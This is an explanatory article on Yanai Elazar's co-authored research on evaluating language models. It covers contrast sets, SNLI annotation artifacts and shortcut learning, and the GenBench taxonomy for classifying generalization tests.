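# Yanai Elazar on evaluating language models with contrast sets and the GenBench taxonomy

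## Elazar's part in this work and why a high test score can mislead

Yanai Elazar is a computer scientist at Bar-Ilan University in Israel. He studies language models, programs that learn patterns from large collections of text and use them to write, answer questions or sort documents. He co-wrote two papers on how to test such models. One, from 2020, introduced contrast sets, groups of test questions that experts make by editing an existing question just enough to change its right answer. The other, from 2023, introduced the GenBench taxonomy, which classifies tests of generalization, a model's ability to handle material unlike what it learned from. Both papers begin with the problem that a model can score very well on a standard test and still lack the skill the test is supposed to measure.

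Elazar earned his doctorate at Bar-Ilan University under Yoav Goldberg. In 2020 he won a Google PhD fellowship in natural language processing (NLP), the computational study of human language. The Jewish Press (2020) reported that only four doctoral students worldwide received one in that category. He then did postdoctoral work at the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle and at the University of Washington. On 14 August 2025 he announced that he was joining Bar-Ilan as an assistant professor. He lists his interests on his Bar-Ilan page as interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), data attribution (tracing a model's behaviour back to the data it learned from) and evaluation. He writes that he aims to study "how, when, and why such models work (and when they don't)".

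Elazar led neither paper. Matt Gardner of the Allen Institute led the contrast sets project, published as *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020). The other 25 authors are listed alphabetically, so Elazar's position doesn't show how much he contributed. He was still a doctoral student then, and the paper lists both the Allen Institute and Bar-Ilan as his affiliations. He is fifth of 20 authors on the GenBench paper, *A taxonomy and review of generalization research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2023). Its corresponding authors are Dieuwke Hupkes, Mario Giulianelli and Verna Dankers. Hupkes also leads the wider GenBench project, while the University of Amsterdam (2023) called Giulianelli the lead author in its announcement. Because both papers present the claims of large teams, neither should be read as Elazar's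 personal theory of evaluation.

### What a test score measures

A language model contains a very large number of adjustable values. Developers train it by showing it examples and adjusting those values so that its outputs move closer to the desired ones. Since about 2018 they have usually done this in two stages. In pretraining, they train the model on a huge body of general text, typically to guess a missing word or the next one, which requires no human labeling. In fine-tuning, they train it further on a much smaller set of examples of one task, such as film reviews that people have labeled as positive or negative. The answer that a dataset counts as correct for an example is called the gold label. Many current models don't need fine-tuning on a particular task, because a user can describe the task in a prompt.

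To find out whether a model has learned a task, researchers need to test it on examples it has not seen. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022), the preprint of the GenBench paper, reports that for decades this was almost the only requirement for a test. Researchers split one collection of examples at random into a training set and a test set. This produces an i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) test set. "Independent" means that drawing one example does not affect which comes next, and "identically distributed" means that all the examples come from the same source with the same probabilities.

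Testing a model on new questions is a sensible safeguard against memorization, because a model that has only stored the training answers will do badly on them. It also gave the field a common way to compare models, and scores rose quickly. On GLUE, a popular suite of language tasks, they went from between 60 and 70 at its release in 2018 to above 90 within a year.

The score estimates something narrower than it appears to, though. Let $p(x, y)$ be the probability of drawing input $x$ with gold label $y$ from the collection. The accuracy of a model $f$ on an i.i.d. test set estimates the probability that $f(x) = y$ for a fresh draw from $p$. With 10,000 test examples, the estimate is good to within about one percentage point. But $p$ describes a collection that particular people assembled in a particular way. If that collection contains a regularity unrelated to the skill, the regularity appears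 in both the training and test parts, and a model gets full credit for correct answers that rely on it.

### The shortcut in SNLI

The best-known case is the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, or SNLI, which Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) presented in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. Each example has two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and the model must decide how they relate. The label is entailment if the premise makes the hypothesis definitely true, contradiction if it makes the hypothesis definitely false, and neutral if it does neither. One contradiction pairs the premise "A man inspects the uniform of a figure in some East Asian country" with the hypothesis "The man is sleeping".

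The premises were existing captions of Flickr photographs, and about 2,500 paid online workers wrote the hypotheses. For each caption, shown without its photo, a worker wrote three new ones: one definitely true, one possibly true and one definitely false. This produced about 570,000 pairs, of which 10,000 went into the test set.

The team was careful by the usual standards. For about a tenth of the pairs, including the whole test set, four more workers chose a label, and a label became the gold label if at least three of the five people involved agreed on it. They did so for 98% of these pairs. The team also made sure that no caption appeared in both the training set and the test set, so a model couldn't benefit from remembering captions. But this didn't remove the habits of the people writing the hypotheses, which ran across all the captions.

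Three years later Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, went looking for those habits. They called what they found annotation artifacts: patterns that the way people wrote or labelled a dataset has left in it, and that predict the answer without the intended skill. To find telling words they computed, for each word $w$ and each label $c$ in the training set, the pointwise mutual information

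$$\mathrm{PMI}(w, c) = \log \frac{p(w, c)}{p(w)\,p(c)}$$

This measure compares how often the word and the label occur together to how often they would if unrelated. A value of zero means no connection. In an invented example, nine in ten hypotheses containing some word are contradictions, while contradictions make up a third of the data. The ratio inside the logarithm is 0.9 divided by 1/3, or 2.7. A model that answers "contradiction" whenever it meets that word will be right on nine in ten of the training examples containing it, and about as often on such examples in an i.i.d. test set.

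In SNLI, *sleeping*, *tv* and *cat* are words like this. They appear often in contradictions and, according to Gardner and colleagues' summary of the finding, almost never in entailment examples, in either the training set or the test set. Workers probably used *sleeping* because it contradicts almost any description of people doing something, and *cat* because many of the photos show dogs. Negative words such as *nobody* and *no* also point to contradiction. For entailment, workers tended to replace a specific word with a general one (*dog* with *animal*), and for neutral hypotheses they often added a purpose or a cause.

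Some of this may come from the instructions. Every worker saw an example with the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", with "There are animals outdoors" as the true sentence and "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as the one that might be true. *Animal* and *outdoors* are among the words most typical of entailment in SNLI, and purpose clauses are typical of neutral hypotheses.

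Gururangan and colleagues stress that even the most telling words are infrequent, so a model has to combine many weak cues for a shortcut to be useful. Length is one such cue. Half of the hypotheses with twelve or more words and punctuation marks are neutral, and a similar share of those with five or fewer are entailments.

To test how well the cues together predict the label, the team trained fastText, an off-the-shelf text classifier, on the hypotheses alone. The task is to say how the hypothesis relates to the premise, so a model without the premise should do little better than always giving the most common label, which scores 34.3% on SNLI. The fastText model scored 67.0%. The word-based classifier that Bowman and colleagues had built with access to both sentences scored 78.2%, only 11 points more.

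Gururangan and colleagues tested whether better models take the shortcut, since its existence alone does not prove that they do. They divided the test set into "Easy" examples, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "Hard" examples, which it got wrong, and ran three strong models of the day on both. The best model scored 86.5% on the full test set, 93.4% on the Easy part and 72.7% on the Hard part. The other two showed gaps of 21 and 23 points between the Easy and Hard parts. The team concluded that the models relied heavily on artifacts.

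The gap is good evidence that the i.i.d. score overstates these models' ability, but it does not measure by how much. The models probably got some Easy examples right for legitimate reasons, such as having learned that a dog is an animal. They also did not rely only on the shortcut cues that fastText had picked up, since those cues lead to the wrong answer on every Hard example and the models still got around 70% of those examples right. The i.i.d. score counts correct answers from shortcuts and from real knowledge together, so it cannot show how many came from each.

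### Why more of the same data does not help

Collecting more data of the same kind, the usual response to a doubtful measurement, does not correct the bias here. A test set four times as large halves the random error of the estimate but still measures accuracy on a collection in which *sleeping* signals contradiction. Extra training data of the same kind doesn't help either, because it gives the model more evidence that the shortcut works. Gardner and colleagues make this point about projects that rebuild a well-known test set by repeating the original procedure. Such projects can reveal whether a research community has tuned its models to one set of questions, but they cannot remove a bias that comes from the procedure, because the new data will have it too.

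A later dataset, MultiNLI, provides a rough test of whether more varied premises remove these cues. Workers again wrote three hypotheses for each premise, but the premises came from many genres of text instead of photo captions. The variety helped, since the hypothesis-only classifier did less well than on the earlier dataset, but it still scored 53.9%, against 35.4% for always choosing the most common label. On a second test set, with examples from genres absent from the training data, it reached 52.3%. The cues evidently come more from how people write hypotheses on request than from the subject matter.

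Deleting the offending examples can create a new artifact. If one removes every contradiction that contains *no*, the word remains mostly in neutral and entailment examples, and a model can learn that *no* rules out contradiction. Gururangan and colleagues point out that artifacts do not make any individual example incorrect. The problem is the mix of examples, and they suggest balancing the cues across the labels instead of trying to eliminate them. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets to Improve Cross-dataset Generalization* (2019) proposes a training method meant to make models less dependent on the cues. It evaluates models on other datasets, on the grounds that a test distributed like the training data overrates any model that uses the cues.

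Hupkes and colleagues note that artifacts have turned up even in datasets whose creators consciously tried to avoid them, and cite a 2021 paper with Elazar as first author. Gardner and colleagues think it is probably impossible to collect a dataset with no such gaps, because language varies in too many ways at once. Besides workers' word choices, gaps come from the recognizable styles of small groups of writers and from the selection of source texts, which introduces a slant before the writing begins.

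Gardner and colleagues' remedy draws on the minimal pair, an old idea from linguistics. A minimal pair is two words that differ in a single sound and mean different things, such as *bat* and *pat*. Because everything else is the same, the pair shows that English speakers use the difference between *b* and *p* to tell words apart. The same method can be applied to a test question by changing only one detail that matters and checking whether the answer changes as it should. NLP researchers had been building contrasting examples in this spirit for years before 2020, and Gardner and colleagues present their method as a continuation of that work. In SNLI, for example, one could keep the hypothesis "The man is sleeping" and replace the premise about the uniform with "A man naps on a bench". The gold label changes from contradiction to entailment, but the telltale word "sleeping" remains. A model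 that uses only the hypothesis must give the same answer both times, so it gets at least one wrong.

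## Building a contrast set and scoring a model on it

Swapping the premise behind "The man is sleeping" tests a model on one pair of examples. Gardner and colleagues turn the idea into a general method with the help of a geometric picture. Imagine every possible input as a point in space that carries its correct label. Pick one test example $x$, the pivot, and suppose that a function $d$ measures how far apart two inputs are. The local decision boundary around the pivot is the set of all inputs within some distance $\epsilon$ of it, with their correct labels:

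$$\{(x', y') \mid d(x, x') < \epsilon\}$$

"Decision boundary" normally means the surface between regions with different labels. The team uses the term for the labelled points themselves, because text has no smooth space in which to draw a surface. A contrast set $C(x)$ is any sample from this neighbourhood, and its members typically have a different label from the pivot. A model passes the set only if it gets every example right. Contrast consistency is the share of sets the model passes, and the team counts the pivot as part of its set in the published figures.

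Experts decide what counts as a small but meaningful change, without computing $d$ or picking a value for $\epsilon$. Under the all-or-nothing rule, a model that ignores the edited detail, like the hypothesis-only model in the SNLI example, fails every set in which the gold label changes.

Contrast sets test whether a model notices changes that should alter its answer. Adversarial examples test almost the opposite. An attacker changes an input so that the model's answer changes but the gold label doesn't, which shows that the model reacts to details it should ignore. Some later work doesn't keep this distinction. *Evaluating Large Language Models Using Contrast Sets* (2024) replaces words in SNLI hypotheses with synonyms and calls the result a contrast set, and Bhattacharjee, Moraffah and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation*, use the name for rewrites that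 keep the label. Such tests can find real weaknesses (accuracy fell from 89.9% to 72.5% in the synonym test), but a model could pass them by repeating its original answers.

### The procedure

The first step is to list the phenomena the dataset should test. For a parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of a sentence, the list might include which word a prepositional phrase belongs to. Experts then sample pivots from the i.i.d. test set, edit each by hand to target something on the list, and decide the new gold label. Someone else should check the result. For BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions, one person wrote the edits and another verified them. The editors also tag each edit by type to see later which kinds a model gets wrong.

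DROP, for example, contains questions about Wikipedia paragraphs that should require counting, sorting or arithmetic. The paid online workers who wrote the questions left patterns in them. The most common answer to "How many...?" is 2, and questions about the order of events tend to follow the order of the paragraph. Gardner and colleagues added reasoning steps to questions, inverted part of the meaning (*shortest* became *longest*, or *How many countries* became *Which countries*), and changed the order of events. They changed the order by swapping the events in the question, moving them in the passage, or altering their dates so that the other event came first.

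The team wants the people who built a dataset to do this work, because they know best what they meant to test and would find it hard to explain to crowd workers. The team also keeps models out of the editing, because an editor who watches one model's answers will drift toward that model's particular weaknesses, which makes the set a poorer test of other models. Editors may still try a model on a few early edits to see which phenomena deserve time.

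Elazar and his coauthors prefer manual edits to automatic ones because a program that can reliably edit an example to change its correct label usually has to be able to do the task already. They recommend releasing the contrast set together with the dataset, before inflated scores have shaped the field's conclusions. They did not do this with their own ten contrast sets, which they built for datasets already in use.

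For most of the ten datasets, an edit took one to three minutes, or 17 to 50 hours per 1,000 examples. Parsing edits took about 15 minutes each because few sentences allowed the right kind of change, and the annotator had to find a natural replacement phrase and then redo part of the grammatical annotation. Three people spent about 70 hours editing 588 film reviews, or roughly seven minutes per review.

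### The 2020 results

For each dataset, the team tested a model that was at or near the best available at the time. Most were pretrained language models, such as BERT and RoBERTa, fine-tuned on the original training examples and not on any edits. The results in the table date from 2020, and these models are long out of date.

| Dataset | Task | Edits | Sets | Original score | Contrast score | Consistency |
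|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLVR2 | Is a sentence true of two photos? | 994 | 479 | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| IMDb | Is a film review positive or negative? | 488 | 488 | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| MATRES | Which of two events came first? | 401 | 239 | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 |
| UD English | Which word does a prepositional phrase belong to? | 150 | 150 | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |
| Perspectrum | Is an argument for or against a claim? | 217 | 217 | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
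| DROP | Questions that need counting, sorting or arithmetic | 947 | 623 | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Quoref | Questions that need working out who a pronoun refers to | 700 | 415 | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
| ROPES | Applying a cause and effect to a new situation | 974 | 974 | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 |
| BoolQ | Yes/no questions about a paragraph | 339 | 70 | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| MC-TACO | How long, how often or when do events happen? | 646 | 646 | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |

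All scores run from 0 to 100. DROP and Quoref use F1, which gives partial credit for partly correct answers, and the other datasets count only fully correct answers. Every model did worse on the edited examples. The DROP model fell from 79.9 to 54.2, and the IMDb model fell from 93.8 to 84.2. Gardner and colleagues warn against comparing the drops across datasets, because the models and the contrast set designs differ.

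Consistency is even harder to compare across tasks, because it falls as sets grow. A model that gets each example right 90% of the time, with independent errors, will pass 81% of two-example sets but only 53% of six-example sets. Counting the pivot, each Perspectrum set has two examples and the average BoolQ set has almost six, so we can't tell from their consistency scores of 78.8 and 59.0 which task the model handled better.

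### A parser that rarely changes its answer

The parsing result is the most informative of the ten. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase "with local US commanders" modifies *talks*. If that phrase is replaced by "with great urgency", the new phrase modifies *demanded*. One annotator wrote 150 edits like this, half moving the attachment from the noun to the verb and half doing the reverse.

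Since every set is a pair, the percentages convert directly into counts. The parser got 97 of the 150 originals right, 69 of the edits, and both versions in 26 pairs. It got only the original right in 71 pairs and only the edit right in 43, so 114 pairs had exactly one right answer. It got both wrong in the remaining 10. If the errors had been independent, the parser would have got both versions right in about $0.647 \times 0.460 \approx 30\%$ of the pairs, or 45 of them, rather than 17.3%.

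When there are two plausible attachments, a parser that never changed its answer would get exactly one version of every pair right. This parser got exactly one right in about three-quarters of the pairs. It must have changed its answer in the 26 pairs where it got both versions right, and may have done so in the 10 where it got both wrong. Gardner and colleagues write that the parser is "almost always unable to change its attachment", which slightly overstates a clear pattern. There is no such pattern in Perspectrum, where independent errors would give a consistency of 77.4% and the model scored 78.8%.

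The team attributes this to the parser having a fixed preference for one attachment, based on the words before the phrase, such as *demanded talks with*. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, later found a possible source for such preferences. In one of the collections used to train the parser, many of the verb and preposition combinations from the contrast set occur mostly with one attachment. They did not test whether the parser relies on this pattern. The chosen sentences were also difficult before they were edited. The parser scored 64.7% on them, compared with 79% on prepositions in general.

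### Are the edited examples harder?

If the edited examples are harder than the originals or contain more mistakes, a model's lower score on them is poor evidence that it relies on shortcuts. To check, Gardner and colleagues tested themselves on four datasets, using at least 100 original examples and one edited version of each, and nobody answered examples they had written.

Human scores fell by 0.4 points on IMDb, 1.2 on Perspectrum, 3.0 on ROPES and 6.8 on Quoref (from 95.2 to 88.4). The models' scores on the same datasets fell by 9.6, 4.6, 15.2 and 15.1 points, respectively. Greater difficulty therefore cannot explain most of the models' drop on IMDb, Perspectrum or ROPES. It might explain nearly half of the drop on Quoref, although with so few examples some of the human drop could be chance. The four datasets with the largest model drops (DROP, MC-TACO, UD English and NLVR2) had no human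 check.

DROP is the most doubtful of these, because some of its edits add reasoning steps, and the team's own rule is that a contrast set should not introduce new challenges. They say they copied patterns from the training data, where questions about American football often have several steps already. The scores by edit type, which the team tagged in a sample of 100 edits, are better evidence. The model scored 67.5 on edits that added steps, 53.2 on those that inverted meaning and 47.3 on those that reordered events. Without the added-step edits the average would be about 51, so these edits raised the contrast score. The model scored lowest on the reordering edits, which break the habit of asking about events in paragraph order.

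Comparison with humans may be the best available check on difficulty. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), which tests models on altered versions of familiar tasks, notes that difficulty may have no objective measure. For example, one could argue that addition is harder in base 11 than in base 10 because base 11 has an extra digit, or that it is harder in base 9 because the sums are longer.

### Why passing proves little

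Gardner and colleagues say that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power". A model that fails a set is wrong somewhere near the pivot, but a model that passes may still be wrong on other nearby inputs, because the editors can label only a few of them. This limitation, which ordinary test sets share, makes contrast consistency an upper bound on how well the model's answers match the correct ones in that neighbourhood.

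*Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (2020) compares the experts' edits of 76 IMDb reviews with those of a program that searches for small edits that change a model's prediction. The edits were similar in size but generally changed different parts of the text, so the experts left out changes that the program found.

The choice of edits can also make a set too easy to pass. *Competency Problems* argues that edits should change the label only about half the time. A simplified version of the argument goes as follows. Let $p$ be the share of original reviews containing some word that are positive, and let $s$ be the probability that an edit flips the label. If editors leave the word in place, the share of positive reviews among the edited ones is

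$$p(1-s) + (1-p)s$$

When $s = 1/2$, this equals one half whatever $p$ was, and the word no longer predicts the label. When $s = 1$, it equals $1-p$, so the word predicts the opposite label. The full proof assumes that edits to different words are independent. The paper acknowledges that this is unrealistic for human editing and offers the half-and-half rule as a guideline.

They then checked two of the 2020 sets. In BoolQ, where the typical word had an $s$ of 0.43, almost no word in the edited questions still predicted the answer. In IMDb, every edit flipped the label, but the word cues stayed much the same instead of reversing, probably because the editors had replaced the words that signalled sentiment. In one review, "I felt quite sick by the end" became "I felt quite happy by the end". A model that only weighs positive and negative words can label both versions correctly. This weakens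 the 2020 paper's interpretation of the high IMDb consistency as a sign that models already captured sentiment relatively well.

Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024), in *COMPL-AI Framework*, later used the two sets to measure robustness in an unofficial test suite for the EU's AI Act. GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading model, scored 0.985 on IMDb and 0.867 on BoolQ. The IMDb score shows that the model could handle these particular edits, but falls well short of showing that it is robust. Low scores also need careful interpretation. Mistral-7B, a small open model, scored 0.12 on IMDb, where random guessing would score 0.5. The suite shows the model the original review with its answer before asking about the edited one, so a model that copies the earlier answer will be wrong. Such copying may explain the low score better than an inability to recognise a bad review.

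### Automating the work

The most common complaint about contrast sets is the labour of making them. *Enhancing NLP Robustness and Generalization through LLM-Generated Contrast Sets* (2025) calls the manual method hard to scale and uses Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to generate sets of 3,000 examples for SNLI. Gardner and colleagues had already argued that a set only needs to be large enough to support a conclusion. The margin of error on the contrast score is about five percentage points with Perspectrum's 217 edits, and would be a little over one with 3,000. The extra precision is useful for comparing similar models, but it is hardly needed to detect a drop of 25 points, and it doesn't correct errors caused by wrong labels.

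Getting the labels right is the harder problem. *Linguistically-Informed Transformations (LIT)* (2020) generates edits with a detailed hand-built grammar, but people still choose which phenomena to test. *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?* (2024) searches existing multiple-choice questions for suitable ones instead of writing new ones. Factual questions without a supporting passage are harder to edit, because the edited question needs an answer that is true in the real world. *Exploring Contrast Consistency of Open-Domain Question Answering Systems on Minimally Edited Questions* (2023) reports that automatically generated questions contain too many errors for this purpose.

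Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, found that using a language model introduces a bias even when it only checks the labels. They had three models (GPT-6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash) judge pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical respect, where people had already voted on which sentence was better. When asked to choose the better sentence in the English pairs, the models agreed with the human majority about 94% to 95% of the time, slightly more often than a panel of five people did. But they caught only 9% to 20% of the pairs whose official label people had rejected, while a single human judge caught 47%. These rates are rough because there were only 19 such pairs.

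The more important finding concerns pairs that people accepted but the main checker model flagged. Ten smaller open models scored 18.9 points lower on these pairs than on accepted pairs that the checker did not flag. Deleting everything the checker flagged raised the models' scores by 5.6 points, while deleting the same number of pairs at random left them unchanged. A repeat in Dutch found a gap of 13.4 points. This supports keeping models out of the process, though for a different reason from the one given in 2020, which was that a model would fill the set with its own failures. Here the checker removed failures that it shared with the models under test. The ranking of the ten models barely changed, so the harm is mainly to claims about how good they are.

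### Recent results

In formal logic, a program can supply correct labels without any such judge. In *Beyond Surface Forms*, Thatikonda, Buntine and Shareghi (2026) start with each problem written in logical notation, change one operator (*or* to *and*, for example), and run a solver to find the new answer. A language model then rewrites the affected sentence to match. This largely answers the 2020 objection that automatic editing requires a model that can already do the task, but only for problems that people can translate into logic.

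They tested seven open models with between 1 and 27 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading systems. On FOLIO, a collection of logic problems in ordinary English, edits that kept the answer changed accuracy by less than 6 points in either direction, so rewriting alone did little harm. Edits that changed the answer lowered accuracy by 16 to 29 points for six of the models and by 5 for the seventh. Depending on the model, between 16% and 42% of responses to the problems with changed answers repeated the old answer. The models may have remembered the original problems, or they may have reasoned badly and happened to reach the old answer. On a second collection, about putting objects in order, the effect ranged from a 3-point gain to a 13-point drop.

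*Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) applies similar logic to more capable models, using pairs of mechanics problems, one flawed and one valid. In one family of 20 pairs, GPT-6 Luna rejected 19 of the flawed problems but also flagged 15 of the valid ones, so it got both halves right in at most 5 pairs. Gemini 3.8 Flash made the opposite mistake, accepting every valid problem but rejecting only 2 flawed ones. In another family, Gemini got both halves right in 17 of 18 pairs. Under a different prompt, it rejected all 18 flawed problems in that family but also flagged 8 valid ones, so it got only 10 pairs right.

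## Classifying a generalization test with the GenBench taxonomy

Edited film reviews and social media posts can both test how a sentiment model handles unfamiliar text. A low score on the edited reviews suggests that the model relies on shortcuts, while a low score on the posts may only mean that it wasn't trained on the slang. Hupkes and colleagues wanted a common way to describe such tests because researchers were using "generalization" to mean many different things. Over five years, more than 1,200 papers in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of NLP research, had mentioned the term in their title or abstract.

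Their taxonomy has five axes, each a question with a short list of answers: why researchers run the test, what kind of generalization they want to measure, how the test data differ from the training data, where that difference comes from, and which stages of training and testing it falls between. The team calls this difference a distribution shift. The preprint credits Elazar with contributing to the concept, the data and the writing.

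### Motivation and type of generalization

Researchers with a practical motivation want to know where people can use a model or how to improve it. They might check whether a translation system trained on standard text can handle noisy internet posts. Those with a cognitive motivation compare models with human language users, or study models to form hypotheses about people. Those with an intrinsic motivation want to find out whether a model has learned the task its developers intended, which is the usual reason for building a contrast set. Those with a fairness motivation test whether a model works as well for minority groups as for others. Hupkes and colleagues also include some efficiency research in the fairness category, since more people can use models that need less data and computing power.

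The second axis has six values:

| Type | What is new to the model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Compositional | Combinations of familiar parts | Obeying "jump twice" after learning "jump" and "walk twice" |
| Structural | Grammatical forms | Giving the plural of an invented word such as *wug* |
| Cross-task | The task | Answering questions after training on other tasks |
| Cross-lingual | The language | Classifying Japanese text after fine-tuning on English |
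| Cross-domain | The topic, style or period | Reading news from years after the training data |
| Robustness | The absence of accidental patterns from the training data | Judging an edited film review |

Compositional tests check whether a model gives a new combination the right meaning, while structural tests look only at form. Compositionality is therefore hard to test in language models, whose input and output are both text, and the team leaves open how to do it. Cross-domain and robustness tests can also look alike. Researchers usually know when they are changing domains, but robustness problems tend to come from quirks of data collection that nobody intended or noticed.

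### How the data differ

The probability of drawing input $x$ with gold label $y$ splits into two factors:

$$p(x, y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$$

Here $p(x)$ describes how common each input is, and $p(y \mid x)$ describes how likely each label is for a given input. The training data (tr) and test data (tst) can differ in either factor or in both:

| Shift type | Inputs | Labels for a given input |
|---|---|---|
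| Covariate | $p_{\mathrm{tst}}(x) \neq p_{\mathrm{tr}}(x)$ | $p_{\mathrm{tst}}(y \mid x) = p_{\mathrm{tr}}(y \mid x)$ |
| Label | $p_{\mathrm{tst}}(x) = p_{\mathrm{tr}}(x)$ | $p_{\mathrm{tst}}(y \mid x) \neq p_{\mathrm{tr}}(y \mid x)$ |
| Full | $p_{\mathrm{tst}}(x) \neq p_{\mathrm{tr}}(x)$ | $p_{\mathrm{tst}}(y \mid x) \neq p_{\mathrm{tr}}(y \mid x)$ |

If neither factor differs, the test is i.i.d.

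The team illustrates label shift with the phrase "it doesn't run", which is a complaint about software but praise for mascara. A model that learned the phrase from software reviews will get the mascara review wrong, but it is hard to call this a failure to generalize, because the words alone don't determine the answer. Researchers therefore usually try to remove label shift before testing, for example by adding the product to the input. "Software: it doesn't run" and "mascara: it doesn't run" are then different inputs, each with a stable label, so the label shift becomes a covariate shift. If the training data includes both kinds of review, there may be no shift left.

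Real collections rarely fit the definitions neatly. Mascara reviews also contain different words from software reviews, so comparing the two collections would strictly involve a full shift. The team would normally classify it as a covariate shift, because they assume that a change of domain doesn't change the labelling rule if the task stays the same. A clearer example of full shift is pretraining a model on music to see whether this helps it learn a language.

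For contrast sets, the formula shows why a covariate shift can expose a shortcut. In the SNLI example, an editor changes the premise behind "The man is sleeping" and labels the new pair by the usual rule. For a model that reads both sentences, $p(y \mid x)$ is unchanged. But a model that reads only the hypothesis $h$ and ignores the premise $r$ has to rely on

$$p(y \mid h) = \sum_r p(y \mid h, r)\,p(r \mid h)$$

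In the training data, the premises paired with this hypothesis mostly describe people who are awake. The editor adds one about a man taking a nap. This changes $p(r \mid h)$ and therefore $p(y \mid h)$, so the shortcut stops working while the intended rule still gives the right answer.

On the shift axis, GenBench gives the same label to a test on reviews of an unfamiliar product, where the model's shortcuts may all still work. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) describes a framework called OoDBench+ that would separate the two cases. In a diversity shift, the test inputs come from a region that the training data did not cover. In a correlation shift, accidental associations in the training data change or reverse. GenBench captures some of this difference on its second axis, where the test on the unfamiliar product is labeled cross-domain and the other is labeled robustness.

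The shift axis has two further values. "Multiple shifts" describes an experiment with more than one shift, for instance one before fine-tuning and another after it. "Assumed shift" means that researchers say their test data differ from the training data but have neither checked this nor based it on earlier research. Sometimes the difference is plausible on linguistic grounds, sometimes the researchers had the training data but did no extensive analysis, and sometimes they could not get the data. BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks for language models, is an example of unavailable data. Several of its tasks are meant to measure generalization, but the training data of the models in its experiments are not public.

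### Where the difference comes from, and where it lies

The fourth axis, shift source, records how much control the experimenters had. In a naturally occurring shift they use two existing collections, such as news and telephone calls, and control neither. With partitioned natural data they take one existing collection and choose how to split it. Formally, they pick a property $\tau$ and a rule $f$ that decides which examples go where:

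$$p(x_{\mathrm{tst}}, y_{\mathrm{tst}}) = p(x_{\mathrm{base}}, y_{\mathrm{base}} \mid f_{\mathrm{test}}(\tau) = \text{true})$$

If $\tau$ is sentence length, for example, $f_{\mathrm{test}}$ might be true for sentences of more than 20 words and $f_{\mathrm{train}}$ for the rest. In a generated shift, one side is natural and researchers build the other for the test, as with contrast sets. In fully generated data, both sides are artificial, which gives the most precise control but leaves open whether the result will hold for ordinary text.

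The fifth axis, shift locus, shows which part of a model's development the test can say something about:

- **Train–test:** the shift lies between the test and the data of a model trained in one stage.
- **Finetune train–test:** the shift lies between the fine-tuning data and the test.
- **Pretrain–train:** the shift lies between pretraining and later training, and the final test is i.i.d. with the later training data.
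- **Pretrain–test:** researchers test a pretrained model directly, usually by prompting it.
- **Multiple loci:** shifts lie between several stages.

A pretrain–train experiment can show that one way of pretraining prepares models better for new tasks, but it cannot show that the fine-tuned model performs well on unfamiliar data, because the final test contains none.

### Two evaluation cards

Hupkes and colleagues want authors to publish an evaluation card, a single table showing where their experiments fall on the five axes. The project's website has a form that generates one. The two example cards below apply the definitions above to experiments that use the IMDb contrast sets. The GenBench team did not write either card.

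| Axis | BERT, fine-tuned on the original reviews | Prompted model with undisclosed training data |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Intrinsic | Intrinsic |
| Generalization type | Robustness | Robustness |
| Shift type | Covariate | Assumed |
| Shift source | Generated shift | Generated shift, if there is a shift |
| Shift locus | Finetune train–test | Pretrain–test |

BERT's pretraining data also differ from film reviews, but the first card leaves this out because the experiment does not examine pretraining. If the researchers also compared BERT with RoBERTa to see which pretraining works better, the experiment would have multiple loci.

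In the first experiment, the researchers can search the fine-tuning data and confirm that it contains no edited reviews. BERT's original pretraining data cannot contain them either, since the model came out in 2018 and the edits in 2020. The edited reviews are therefore new to the model. If accuracy falls as it did in the 2020 study, the edits are the likely cause, because human accuracy barely fell.

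The second experimenter can't draw either inference. If the model gets 98% of the edited reviews right, it may have learned to judge sentiment, or it may have been trained on the reviews and their labels. If it does better on the originals than on the edits, it may be using shortcuts, or it may have memorized the originals. The experimenter also can't tell which stage of training produced the result. The score still measures how often the model judges these particular reviews correctly, but whether an error is a failure to generalize depends on training data the experimenter hasn't seen. GPT-4 Turbo's high score on these sets is ambiguous in the same way.

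### What the review found

To map the field, the team searched the ACL Anthology for papers with a form of *generalize* or *generalization* in the title or abstract. They excluded papers that used the word in another sense, tested only on random splits, or combined text with images or other media. One person labelled each remaining paper on all five axes and a second checked the labels. If the two could not agree, a third person joined them.

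All the percentages here come from the preprint, which covers 619 experiments in 449 papers. The journal version covers more than 700 experiments, according to the abstract on GenBench's results page, so its percentages may differ.

Practical motivations were by far the most common, while fairness accounted for 3%. Cross-domain tests made up more than 30%, and structural and cross-lingual tests were the rarest types. Nearly half of the studies used naturally occurring shifts, and 11% used fully generated data. Most studied covariate shifts, and most placed the shift between the test data and either the training or fine-tuning data.

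The team was most concerned about assumed shifts, whose share had grown over the previous few years. They call this a move "in the wrong direction" and suspect the cause is the use of ever larger general-purpose training collections, many of them not public. Assumed shifts occur mostly in pretrain–test experiments, which fits that explanation but does not show how much of the problem comes from data not being public and how much from researchers not checking data they could have examined.

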